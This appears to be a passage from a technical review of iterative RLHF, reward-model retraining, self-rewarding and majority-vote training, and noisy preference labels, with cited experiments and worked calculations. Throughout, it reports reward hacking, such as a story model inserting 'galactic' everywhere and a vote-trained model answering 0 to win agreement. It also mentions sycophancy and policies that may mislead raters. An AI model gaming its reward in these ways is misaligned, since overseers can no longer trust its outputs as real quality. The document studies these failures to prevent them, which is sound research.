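They then ran a controlled test with two policies. The first policy's reward model learned from about 44,000 comparisons of answers by a model with no preference training. The second policy's reward model learned from the same total number, with about 15,000 comparisons each from that model, from best-of-n sampling (usually the best of 16) and from the weekly policies. All other settings were the same, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. The amount of data can't explain this, so comparisons of better answers must be worth more. But only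 a third of the mixture came from the weekly policies, so the test doesn't separate the benefit of repeated rounds from that of a single round of best-of-16.

Even after the updates, crowdworkers' ratings of the weekly policies did not match the reward model's predictions. Bai and colleagues also worried that RLHF makes a policy's text less varied, which would make the new comparisons less informative. As a partial remedy, they deployed policies from several rounds and stages of training at once.

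New labels also help only if annotators are asked the right question. Some of the team's earlier policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure, because training had pushed them too far towards harmlessness. More labels of the same kind would not have helped much, because crowdworkers labelled the harmlessness data by picking the *more* harmful of two answers. Policies trained on those choices learned what to avoid but little about how to answer a delicate question well. The team partly fixed the problem by training on more helpfulness prompts, and planned to have crowdworkers pick the best answer in future.

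### Why unlimited data may not be enough

One might hope to avoid the extra rounds by collecting a huge number of comparisons at the start. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that this can fail even with unlimited data. Let L_π(φ) be the reward-model loss averaged over comparisons of text from the policy π. Let φ₀ be the weights that minimise it for the starting policy π₀, and φ_k the weights that minimise it for a later policy π_k. By definition,

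$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi_k}(\phi_0) \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}_{\pi_k}(\phi_k)$$

More comparisons of the starting policy's text bring the reward model closer to φ₀, but scoring the later policy's text requires φ_k. More such data therefore cannot close any gap between the two losses, and a policy trained against φ₀ may never reach the best policy.

In a hypothetical example, readers like paragraphs best at 100 words, but the reward model can only score length along a straight line. If it is trained on paragraphs of 40 to 80 words, it learns that longer is better, and another million comparisons in that range would not change that. The policy then writes paragraphs of 150 words, and later 200. If the developer then trains the same reward model on paragraphs of 120 to 160 words, it learns that shorter is better. No straight line fits readers' preferences at all lengths, but retraining often and changing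 the policy in small steps can keep its paragraphs near 100 words.

Ackermann and colleagues assume that the reward model is too simple to represent people's preferences exactly, and the argument depends on this assumption. If the reward model could represent them, one setting of its parameters would fit all text. Unlimited data from the starting policy would reveal that setting, because a language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability. The assumption is plausible for real reward models, but the inequality doesn't give the size of the gap. In a toy problem with a four-unit reward model, the gap was large enough for the true reward to improve and then worsen.

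### Reweighting the old comparisons

New labels are the direct remedy, but Ackermann and colleagues tried to do without them. They kept the original comparisons and multiplied the loss on each pair by a weight:

$$w(x,y_c,y_r)=\frac{\pi_k(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_k(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_0(y_r\mid x)}$$

If the current policy is twice as likely as the starting policy to write each of the two texts, the pair gets a weight of four. Averaged over enough data, the weighted loss equals the loss on the current policy's own text. With real data, the weights can become extreme. For two texts of 100 tokens, if each token is 5% more likely than before, the weight is about 17,000, and a few such pairs would dominate the loss. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raised each weight to the power 0.001, which turns 17,000 into 1.01. They also used a second adjustment that brings the weight even closer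 to 1, so the reward model trains on almost evenly weighted data.

Between rounds, they also reset parts of the reinforcement-learning algorithm and measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. To separate the effects, they used each version of the method to train a 1-billion-parameter policy to summarise Reddit posts. An 8-billion-parameter gold model compared the resulting summaries with reference summaries.

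| Method | Summaries preferred to the reference |
|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the new KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Changing the KL reference while keeping the old reward model produced 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained. This fits poorly with the diagnosis, because the new reference lets the policy move further from the text the reward model was trained on, which should have made results worse if that reward model was already misleading the policy. Weakening the original penalty also helped, though less than the full method. The retrained reward model may account for the remaining points, but each row is a single run, and repeated runs in the main experiment varied by two or three points.

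The full method held up in other settings. It averaged a 73.6% win rate over three runs, compared with 62.9% for standard PPO. When a commercial language model, GPT-4.1 nano, supplied the labels and judged the results, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. In a longer run, the win rate reached 74.4% after four rounds and 74.9% after five, so the gains were levelling off.

If the policy has learned a new trick that appears in none of the original pairs, reweighting those pairs can't expose it, and only new labels can. Retraining on new labels could still entrench an error instead of removing it, because the policy generates the reward model's next training set, as *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) points out.

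### Four rounds against a gold model

Wolf and colleagues tested the whole loop with new labels in every round. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and they used a gold model with 7 billion in place of people. Each round used a new proxy reward model with 70 million parameters (160 million in some runs), 6,000 steps of PPO, and 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public collection of chatbot requests. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy's answers to 2,000 unseen instructions with both the proxy and the gold model.

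They ran four rounds, varied what each round inherited from the earlier ones, and repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds. Their KL penalty was close to zero, so little kept the policy from exploiting the proxy.

| Carried over | Options | Result by the fourth round |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round only; a sample of constant size from all rounds; all rounds pooled | Pooling did best, and sampling came slightly ahead of the latest round only |
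| Reward models | Latest; mean score of all; lowest score of all; averaged weights | Little difference at 70 million parameters; at 160 million, the mean and lowest scores came close to pooling |
| Starting policy | Base policy; blend of earlier policies; latest policy | Restarting from the base was safest, and continuing from the latest was worst |

When the researchers pooled the data and restarted from the base policy, the gap between the proxy and gold scores shrank from round to round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed above zero even at that divergence, however the researchers combined the preference data. The gains flattened after about three rounds, and some overfitting remained after four with every option they tested.

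The advantage of pooling was clearest at divergences between 50 and 200, but pooling also means more data. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had 4,000 comparisons and the others had 1,000. Gao and colleagues' reward models needed about 2,000 to do much better than chance. That threshold may not apply to a different dataset, but part of the improvement could come simply from adding data to a reward model that started with too little.

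Still, the two options that kept the dataset at a constant size also improved on the first round, so newer comparisons help. But a sample with only a quarter of its comparisons from the latest round did slightly better than an entirely new set. A likely reason is that a policy restarting from the base first produces the kinds of text that the earlier rounds covered.

### Restarting or continuing

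Policies that continued from the previous round overfitted again in the second, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Policies that restarted from the base model, using the same sampled data, improved every round. A better reward model evidently doesn't undo what a policy has already learned from a worse one. Wolf and colleagues also point out that the policy's text becomes less varied after prolonged training, which leaves reinforcement learning with fewer alternatives to reward.

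Restarting the policy each round discards good learned behavior along with bad, which limits how much the loop can improve it. One compromise was to blend the weights of the last round's starting policy with those of its trained policy. Performance then improved steadily on average, but blending could not recover runs that had overfitted badly. The choice of starting weights also matters in experiments on whether traits grow between model versions.

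Ackermann and colleagues continued from the latest policy each time, and their results improved for five rounds. The two findings are probably compatible because the setups differed. Ackermann and colleagues trained their reward models on about 278,000 comparisons and set the KL penalty coefficient, β, at 0.05 in most runs, while Wolf and colleagues had 1,000 comparisons a round and almost no KL penalty. Continuing from the latest policy seems safe if the previous round stopped before doing much damage.

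### What a fixed gold model leaves out

Average scores can hide errors at the top of the range, which training pushes the policy toward. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the whole distributions of proxy and gold scores, after rescaling both to the same mean and spread. In every round, the difference between the distributions grew again at high KL divergence, and it grew fastest in the first round. This measure can also miss disagreements, since two reward models can produce the same distribution of scores while giving the high scores to different texts.

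Nor does theory guarantee that the loop settles down. Wolf and colleagues borrow the idea of a stable model from research on predictions that change what they predict. A reward model with weights φ* is stable if

$$\phi^{*}=\arg\min_{\phi}\;\mathcal{L}_{\pi(\phi^{*})}(\phi)$$

where π(φ*) is the policy that results from optimising against φ*. Retraining on that policy's text would give the same reward model back. Known theorems promise steady convergence to such a point if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's text. Reinforcement learning generally breaks that condition, because a slight change in the scores can send the policy somewhere else.

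The larger limitation is that one unchanging gold model both supplied the labels and graded the results. If it gave high scores to confident nonsense, each round would have trained the proxy to reproduce that error more accurately, and the measured gap would still have shrunk. Human labellers have similar biases. Bai and colleagues found that their crowdworkers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. People's standards also change over five weeks, and Wen and colleagues' experiments suggest that a better policy may be better at misleading them. The gold-model experiment shows that retraining can bring a proxy closer to a consistent evaluator, at least for a 410-million-parameter policy.

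In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a larger policy, with 35 billion parameters, to write stories. By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. They also retrained a reward model on exploits that a language model had spotted during training, but this did not prevent reward hacking. Retraining on known exploits is a narrower remedy than collecting several rounds of new preferences, so the result is stronger evidence against a one-off repair than against repeated feedback.

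### Which text to label

A new batch of labels can also miss the error that matters. Suppose one text in 1,000 contains a trick that the reward model overrates by 1 point. More than a third of the time, a batch of 1,000 labelled texts will contain no examples of it. If the weight on the KL penalty, β, is 0.1, the policy that best balances reward against the penalty multiplies the odds of the trick by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and uses it in 96% of its texts. People would see the problem at once in the next round of labelling, after the policy had already adopted the trick.

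Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, try to find such errors before optimisation begins. They consider all the rewards that stay close to the current judge's scores, and the policy that each reward would produce. They then sample texts for expert labelling in proportion to the highest probability that any of these policies would give each text. In experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), correcting the judge with labels on the unoptimised model's typical output left reward hacking in place. Labels on the specially sampled texts reduced it. This supports the second view's basic idea that labels help most on the text optimisation will lead to, but it also shows that recent labels can be on the wrong texts.

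Labellers may also never see some good answers. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) notes that if a policy gives the best answer only a small probability, ordinary sampling may never produce it, so labellers can't prefer it.

More frequent rounds would catch exploits sooner, but every round needs new annotations and another training run. Both the review *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) and Dandapanthula and colleagues cite this expense as a drawback of the method. Wolf and colleagues could run four rounds with eight seeds because a model did the labelling.

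## The view that a model can train on its own judgments

People who hold the third view have the writing model label its own text, which avoids paying for new human labels in every round. They argue that judging a text is often easier than writing it, so a model's judgments can contain information that most of its first drafts lack.

Suppose a model writes four paragraphs on why bread rises, and only one mentions gluten. A single request will probably produce a paragraph without it. But when the model compares the four, it may pick the one with gluten every time, because seeing the word is enough for it to draw on what it has learned about dough. Training on those picks makes the model mention gluten in more first drafts. It doesn't learn a new fact this way, but it more often uses one it already had.

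Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, call this difference the generation-verification gap. They add that people can't give useful feedback on problems they can't solve. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, criticize RLHF on similar grounds, arguing that human preferences may limit a model to human-level performance and that a frozen reward model can't improve while the policy does.

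The gap is easiest to see when something outside the model does the checking. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an antiderivative, which is hard to find but easy to check by plugging in numbers. A program that does this stays equally reliable however the model changes, so the paper separates such external checks from rewards that come from the model's own outputs. No such program exists for a paragraph about bread, so the only check left is the model's own opinion.

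### From constitutional AI to self-rewarding models

Researchers at Anthropic took an early step in this direction in 2022 with constitutional AI. A language model criticises and revises answers using a written list of principles (the constitution), and its feedback provides the data for a reward model. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, this reward model stays fixed while reinforcement learning trains the policy. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from AI feedback, since a model replaces the human labellers used in RLHF. Yuan and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison by Lee and colleagues in which the two methods performed about equally well.

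Yuan and colleagues dropped the separate reward model, so that one model both writes and judges, and both abilities can change in every round. They started with Llama 2, a model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. A model had written the verdicts in those examples, and the researchers kept only verdicts that ranked the answers as people had. The result was model 1. Each later round had five steps:

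1. A fixed model writes new prompts in the style of the human-written ones.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores every answer three times from 0 to 5, with points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, and the three scores are averaged.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a preference pair, unless they tie.
5. DPO trains the next model on these pairs.

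Model 1 produced 3,964 pairs, which trained model 2, and model 2 produced 6,942 pairs for model 3.

| Measure | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, according to GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4's marks for writing, humanities and similar tasks, out of 10 | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
| GPT-4's marks for maths, code and reasoning, out of 10 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
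| Agreement with people on which of two answers is better | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length, relative to model 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

GPT-4 gave the marks in the first three rows. In direct comparisons, it rated model 2's answer better than model 1's on 55.5% of prompts and model 1's better on 11.7%, with ties on the rest. The only human check of the answers was small, covering 50 prompts. Three of the researchers compared each model's answer with a baseline's, without knowing which was which, and later models won by larger margins. This agrees with GPT-4's ratings, but the three researchers had designed the method they were judging.

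The evidence that the judge improved itself is weaker than it looks in the table. Without the 1,630 judging examples, the baseline model agreed with people on 65.1% of pairs. Adding the examples, which had been filtered using human rankings, raised agreement to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-training added only three points. The wording of the scoring prompt mattered far more than those rounds. With a different five-point prompt, the baseline model agreed with people on 26.6% of pairs.

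Every 200 training steps, Yuan and colleagues also had Anthropic's Claude 2 compare the latest answers with earlier ones to help them decide when to stop training. The results therefore don't show what happens when a model's own judgments are also used to decide when to stop. Answers more than doubled in length, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed to the higher scores. They leave open whether reward hacking occurred, and expect the gains to level off in practice.

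The win rate did not improve in mathematics or logical reasoning. Accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell slightly, from 60.3% for model 1 to 57.7% for model 3. Yuan and colleagues conclude that their training mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. This fits the gluten example. They also blame the lack of improvement on their human-written prompts, few of which involved reasoning.

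### What the 2026 theory guarantees

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, set out to prove that such loops improve a model instead of making it degenerate. For the proof, they replace the prompted score out of 5 with the logarithm of the probability the model gives its own answer:

$$r_t(y\mid x)=\log \pi_t(y\mid x)$$

Here π_t is the model in round t. An answer earns a high reward if the model was already likely to write it. Putting this reward into the formula for the best KL-penalised policy, with the current model as the reference, gives

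$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

When β is 1, each round squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model gives one answer a 60% probability and another 40%, the first rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. The theorem requires a much smaller β, which makes the most likely answer's probability approach 100% faster.

The theorem bounds how often the final model is still undecided. Let y_T* be the answer that the model considers most likely after T rounds. With high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

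$$\text{undecided share}\;\lesssim\;\frac{A+B_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,\sqrt{n}},\qquad A=c^{-1/2},\qquad B_T=\kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

The undecided share is the share of prompts on which the model gives y_T* a probability of 1−δ or less. A does not depend on the number of rounds, and B_T is the starting model's remaining influence. Each round uses n pairs of answers. κ₀ measures how undecided the starting model is. It is the average of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely answer, so it is 2 if that probability is 50% on every prompt and 100 if it is 1% on every prompt. The proof assumes that, on every prompt and in every round, the most likely answer has a probability of at least c and a log probability at least γ above that of the second most likely answer. It also assumes that the class of models being trained contains the best policy for the objective.

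With n at 10,000 and c at 0.01, every round after the first divides B_T by about 3.3. Fu and colleagues think self-rewarding works because the influence of a poor starting model fades exponentially, whereas a single round can fail badly if n isn't much larger than κ₀. But under their definitions no favourite starts below c, so κ₀ can't exceed 1/c. B_T is therefore never larger than A, and all the later rounds together can at most halve the bound.

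The bound is weak for long texts. If each of a paragraph's 100 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole paragraph has a probability of about 0.000027, and c can be no larger. Even if we ignore γ and δ, each round would need nearly 4 million pairs to bring 1/√(nc) down to 0.1, while Yuan and colleagues used a few thousand.

The theorem doesn't involve correctness. If a model's favourite paragraph wrongly describes yeast as giving off oxygen, the theorem guarantees that the model will write that paragraph more reliably. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds make the model consistent with itself rather than aim at an external preference. They argue that this stability lets later rounds learn efficiently, but those rounds still train the model toward its own favourite.

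The proof also uses a different reward, log-probability, whereas the judge in Yuan and colleagues' loop scored answers on specific virtues such as coverage and clarity. Log-probability favours short texts, because every token lowers it. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 50-token text has a log-probability of −5.3 and a 100-token text has one of −10.5. The theory leaves out this bias by assuming that all answers have the same length. When He and colleagues rewarded a model for the probability of its answers, the answers became too brief. Yuan and colleagues' answers grew longer, so the theory seems a poor description of what their judge rewarded.

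### Training on a majority vote

A model can also judge its answers by counting how many agree, without scoring each one. Researchers had already used this method, called self-consistency, to answer maths problems by sampling many solutions and taking the most common final answer. Zuo and colleagues (2025) turned it into a reward in test-time reinforcement learning, which gives 1 to every solution that ends in the majority answer and 0 to the rest. This needs no labels, so a model can train on the problems it is being tested on.

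He and colleagues work out what the reward does to one problem. If p is the share of samples with the majority answer, the best KL-penalised policy gives that answer a share of

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

Suppose a model answers a maths question with 12 in 40% of its samples, 15 in 25%, and a spread of other numbers in the rest. If β is 1 and training reaches the best policy in each round, the shares change as follows.

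| Round | Share answering 12 | Share answering 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 25% |
| 1 | 64% | 15% |
| 2 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 93% | 3% |
| 4 | 97% | 1% |

The calculation is the same whichever answer is right. Accuracy on this question rises from 40% to 97% if the correct answer is 12, but falls from 25% to 1% if it is 15. At the start, a batch of 16 samples would contain a 15 about 99% of the time. After four rounds, it would contain one only about 16% of the time, so if 15 is correct, even a perfect checker would usually find no correct answer among the samples.

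Real training moves only part of the way in each step, but He and colleagues prove that it ends in the same place if the same answer keeps winning the vote and each step raises its share. With few samples, a different answer sometimes wins by chance. He and colleagues call the effect sharpening, because training amplifies what the model already prefers. They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model separately on each of 25 maths problems, using its confidence as the reward instead of a vote. On 22 problems, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether right or wrong. On the other three, it changed whether the model's answer was correct.

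### Why wrong votes can still help

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites a result by Zuo and colleagues in which a 7-billion-parameter model became more accurate than its initial majority votes, which would be impossible if each problem were separate. On a standard set of 500 maths problems, majority votes over the model's answers were right 66.4% of the time before training and 85.2% after. Its average single answer after training was also more accurate than the initial vote.

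Wilson and colleagues attribute this to the model using the same weights for every problem. In their measurements, a problem's own contribution to a training step accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, and the rest came from the other problems in the batch. In the first batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the update still moved the model towards the right answer on 82% of them. After 20 steps, the model's majority answer had become correct on 13 of 66 hard problems that were not in the training data, about three times as many as resampling alone would explain.

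The same effect appeared on a small scale when He and colleagues trained a model on single problems for which it mostly rewarded wrong answers. The model began to answer two unseen problems correctly. Perhaps training on a wrong answer can still strengthen useful habits, such as working in steps, that apply to other problems. But voting did not fully replace an answer key. In Wilson and colleagues' 20-step runs, majority accuracy on the 500 problems rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after training on votes and to 84.5% after training on correct labels.

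Most of these training experiments used models from the Qwen family. Wilson and colleagues warn that Qwen models can improve even when the reward is unrelated to correctness, so an early gain doesn't prove that the votes were informative.

### When training on votes collapses

Shafayat and colleagues ran the loop longer. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model on three collections of problems, with 32 solutions per problem, and tested it on competition problems outside those collections. At its best, the model roughly doubled its starting accuracy on every collection, and on two of them it matched a model trained with correct answers.

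On DAPO, the third and hardest collection, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while training with correct answers kept improving it. When accuracy fell, the model's reward for agreeing with itself and its KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. The model was now writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Accuracy also collapsed on MATH, an easier collection, when training went past two passes over the data.

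A model trained on the majority vote of its own samples can learn to give the same answer to every question, because the vote rewards only agreement. This is worse than settling on a majority for each problem, which at least preserves the majorities that are right. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example of this reward hacking in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on science questions. The model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. It also gave 0 for the top speed of a wheel. All its samples agreed, so each earned the full reward.

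Shafayat and colleagues found several conditions under which accuracy held up:

- **Few problems.** When the model trained on a test of only 30 problems, it settled on one answer to nearly every problem, but accuracy stayed high. Shafayat and colleagues suspect that once all samples agree, the reward no longer pushes the model anywhere, whereas a large collection keeps supplying new disagreements.
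- **Easy problems.** Training on the easiest third of DAPO stayed stable for three passes and did about as well as training on all of DAPO with correct answers. They could find the easy problems without labels, by choosing those where the vote was most lopsided.
- **Fixed votes.** Taking the votes once, from the starting model, kept training stable and gave similar accuracy. The model could then no longer raise its reward by changing what the majority said.

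Wilson and colleagues reached a different conclusion about fixed votes. They found that votes from the starting model were nearly as accurate as fresh votes, but training on the fixed votes produced far less of the improvement that correct labels would bring. They ran only 20 steps, so fresh votes may be better early on but more dangerous later.

He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples, and compared voting with four rewards based on confidence. Performance eventually fell in nearly every setting, and even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes over the data. Like Shafayat and colleagues, they found small datasets safer. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that three Qwen models declined sharply when trained with majority voting, but that training was stable when the votes came from rephrased versions of each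 question. An answer that depends on the exact wording of a question is less likely to win such a vote.

### Keeping the other answers alive

Developers often try to prevent collapse by rewarding variety, and they usually set the strength of that reward by trial and error. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how strong it has to be. In their simplest model, one problem has n possible answers, each answer's reward is the chance that another sample agrees with it, and a second force of strength c pulls all the answers towards equal probability. Suppose one answer has probability M and the others share the rest equally. The two forces balance when

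$$c=\frac{n}{n-1}\,M(1-M)$$

With ten possible answers, one answer always takes over if c is below 0.1, and all ten always end up equally likely if c is above 0.278. Between these values, the outcome depends on where the model starts. A leading answer with a probability of 20% takes over unless c exceeds 0.178, and one with 40% takes over unless c exceeds 0.267, so a smaller c is enough to prevent collapse early in training.

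Where the developer adds the reward for variety also matters. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose seven of eight answers agree and earn 1 each for doing so, and every answer also gets a bonus equal to a coefficient times −log of its share of the group. If the bonus is added before the division, the odd answer earns 2.08 times the coefficient and each of the seven earns 1 plus 0.13 times the coefficient, so the odd answer earns more once the coefficient exceeds 0.514. If the bonus is added afterward, dividing by 0.33 has already tripled the reward for agreeing, so the coefficient has to exceed 1.55 to undo a collapse. Preventing a collapse takes a slightly smaller coefficient, 1.375.

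Hwang and Hwang tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 128 maths problems, chosen so that half of the initial majority answers were wrong. After 200 steps without a bonus, between 66% and 79% of the problems they tracked had collapsed onto one answer. With a bonus coefficient of 0.6, at most 2% had collapsed when the bonus was added before the division, compared with at least 62% when it was added after.

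| Accuracy on the 128 problems | Before training | Voting alone | Voting with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 35.4% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| Another model picks from 32 samples | 60.3% | 52.6% | 56.9% |

Voting alone gave the best single answers because it made the model give its majority answers more often. Its accuracy of 48.1% is about what we would expect if the model settled on its initial majority answer for nearly every problem, since half of those answers were right. The bonus kept more correct answers among the samples, but the model rarely gave them as its final answer. When a separate model trained to check reasoning picked the best of 32 samples, the untrained model's samples gave the highest accuracy, so on these problems the training removed correct answers that a better judge could have picked.

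Hwang and Hwang also prove that, in their single-problem model, a force that treats all answers alike never changes their order. Encouraging variety can keep 15 among the possible answers, but it can't move it ahead of 12. Moving it ahead requires a signal that distinguishes the right answer from the others, such as a verifier's, or the influence of other problems through shared weights, which their theory doesn't cover.

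### Text without a final answer

All of these results on voting come from maths and science questions with short final answers. Two paragraphs on bread are almost never identical, so votes can't be counted by matching their text. A method from He and colleagues instead groups answers by meaning and rewards each answer according to the size of its group. If seven of ten paragraphs say yeast gives off oxygen and three say carbon dioxide, each of the seven would get a reward of 0.7 and each of the three would get 0.3. The reward would reinforce the common mistake, and it would not distinguish a clear paragraph from a clumsy one that makes the same claim.

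A judge that scores paragraphs for clarity and coverage does not reward agreement, so it need not push a model towards one answer for every prompt. The analysis by He and colleagues does not cover this kind of self-rewarding. The direct evidence in this report comes from Yuan and colleagues' three models, whose answers scored higher as they grew longer. Measuring how much of that gain came from padding would require comparing the models' answers at equal length, as Stiennon and colleagues did for summaries.

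## Whether noise in the feedback averages out

Averaging several ratings, as Yuan and colleagues did with their model's scores, reduces only the random part of the error. People who rely on fresh feedback, or on a model's own judgment, need much of the error to be random. Someone who expects a policy to overfit any fixed evaluator can reply that a loop doesn't sample errors at random, because it keeps the texts with the highest scores, and a text can score high through an error in its favor.

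### What flipped labels do to the scores

Say that readers prefer the plain bread paragraph to the gushing one 80% of the time, but a random fifth of the labels flip because of misreadings and stray clicks. If p is the true preference and ε the flip rate, the share of labels favouring the plain paragraph becomes

$$p'=(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

which is 0.68 here. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the reward model's probability matches that share, so the gap between the two scores falls from log(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 to log(0.68/0.32) = 0.75. The plain paragraph still scores higher, and would at any flip rate below 50%.

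Flips increase the number of labels needed to establish the right order. With 11 labels on this pair, the majority favours the wrong paragraph about 1% of the time without flips and 10% of the time with them. With 101 labels, the chance is far below 0.1% even with flips. But the gap stays smaller than it would be without flips, however many labels are collected. At a 20% flip rate, it can't exceed log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, even for a pair on which every reader agrees.

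A developer who knows the flip rate can undo the shrinkage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a corrected version of the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_c,y_r)-\varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_r,y_c)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The second term is the loss with the label reversed. At ε = 0.2 the two terms have weights of 1.33 and −0.33, and their weighted sum, averaged over random flips, equals the loss on clean labels. At ε = 0.5 the denominator is zero, because the labels contain no information. The correction assumes that every pair is equally likely to flip, whereas *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models the chance of a flip as dependent on the content of the pair.

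### Memorising the mistakes

Developers usually collect one label per pair, not 101, so noise has to average out across similar pairs. A reward model that learned only to score plain paragraphs 0.75 higher than gushing ones would have an average loss of 0.63 on pairs like this one. A large model can get a lower loss by memorising which pairs have flipped labels, and every extra pass over the data gives it another chance to do so. Memorising is easier when the dataset is small. If the only pair that mentions sourdough has a flipped label, the model can learn to prefer gushing paragraphs about sourdough, because no other pair provides evidence against that preference.

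*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that reward models tend to memorise such errors. It estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of comparisons between chatbot answers, are noisy. That figure probably includes honest disagreement as well as mistakes. If readers split 60 to 40 on a pair, a label from the minority isn't an error, and a Bradley-Terry model needs such labels to learn that the pair is close.

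Experiments with deliberate noise suggest that moderate amounts do limited damage to rankings. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models for five passes over partly random labels, then tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs. They scored 0.804 with 25% of the labels random, 0.757 with 50% and 0.532 with all of them random. A random label is right about half the time, so making 50% of the labels random flips about 25% of them.

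In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped between 0% and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. The average score gap was more sensitive, and halved when 16% of the labels were swapped for the small model and 33% for the large one. A developer who checks only accuracy would therefore miss most of the change.

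As the real signal in the labels faded, the correlation between a text's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped. Random labels don't favour long answers, but the reward model's scores were still partly ordered by length, so random noise can leave a systematic bias.

Asking labellers to explain their choices may not expose the flips. Wu showed 50 people answers they had just rejected, under a heading that called each one their choice, and asked them to justify it. They failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. *RLTHF* (2025) instead used a model to find doubtful labels. Reversing the 25% of HH-RLHF labels that the model disputed raised a DPO-trained policy's win rate over its starting point from 51.0% to 55.7%. On summaries, reversing 20% raised it only from 59.4% to 60.2%.

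### Choosing the luckiest draft

Gao and colleagues consider a case where the noise is normally distributed, independent of quality, and varies as much as quality does. On average, half of a high score is then noise. Suppose a draft's quality Q and the judge's error E each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that the score Q + E has a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, so the highest score among 16 drafts averages 1.77 × √2 = 2.5, of which 1.25 is quality.

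A perfect judge would have picked a draft with a quality of 1.77, so noise lowers the winner's quality by about 0.5, and the score overstates that quality by 1.25. If the judge's errors are independent between readings, averaging four ratings per draft cuts the variance of the error to a quarter, and the winner's quality rises to 1.58. Writing more drafts also helps. The top-scoring draft of 64 has an average quality of 1.66, although its score of 3.3 overstates its quality by even more.

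This makes the gain smaller but doesn't turn it into a loss. Wu's test of best-of-n was an extreme case of this. Each corrupted reward model chose among up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and the model trained on clean labels served as the gold evaluator. With half the labels swapped, the gold score of the chosen answers stayed flat while the proxy score kept rising. The proxy score rises with n even when it contains no information, because the maximum of a larger set of scores tends to be higher.

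### What it takes for quality to fall

Gao and colleagues' curves fall after their peak, so something other than independent normal noise must be at work. One possibility is that the errors are larger on worse texts. If the judge's error has a standard deviation of s and a correlation of ρ with quality, and both are still normal, the expected quality of a text that scores u is

$$\mathbb{E}[Q\mid Q+E=u]=\frac{1+\rho s}{1+2\rho s+s^2}\,u$$

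With ρ = 0 and s = 1 this is u/2, as before. It turns negative when ρs is below −1, which can happen only if the errors vary more than quality does. If the errors vary twice as much as quality and have a correlation of −0.6 with it, the best-scoring of 16 drafts is 0.22 worse than an average one. A judge that gives padded text higher scores could produce errors like these if writers pad most when they have least to say.

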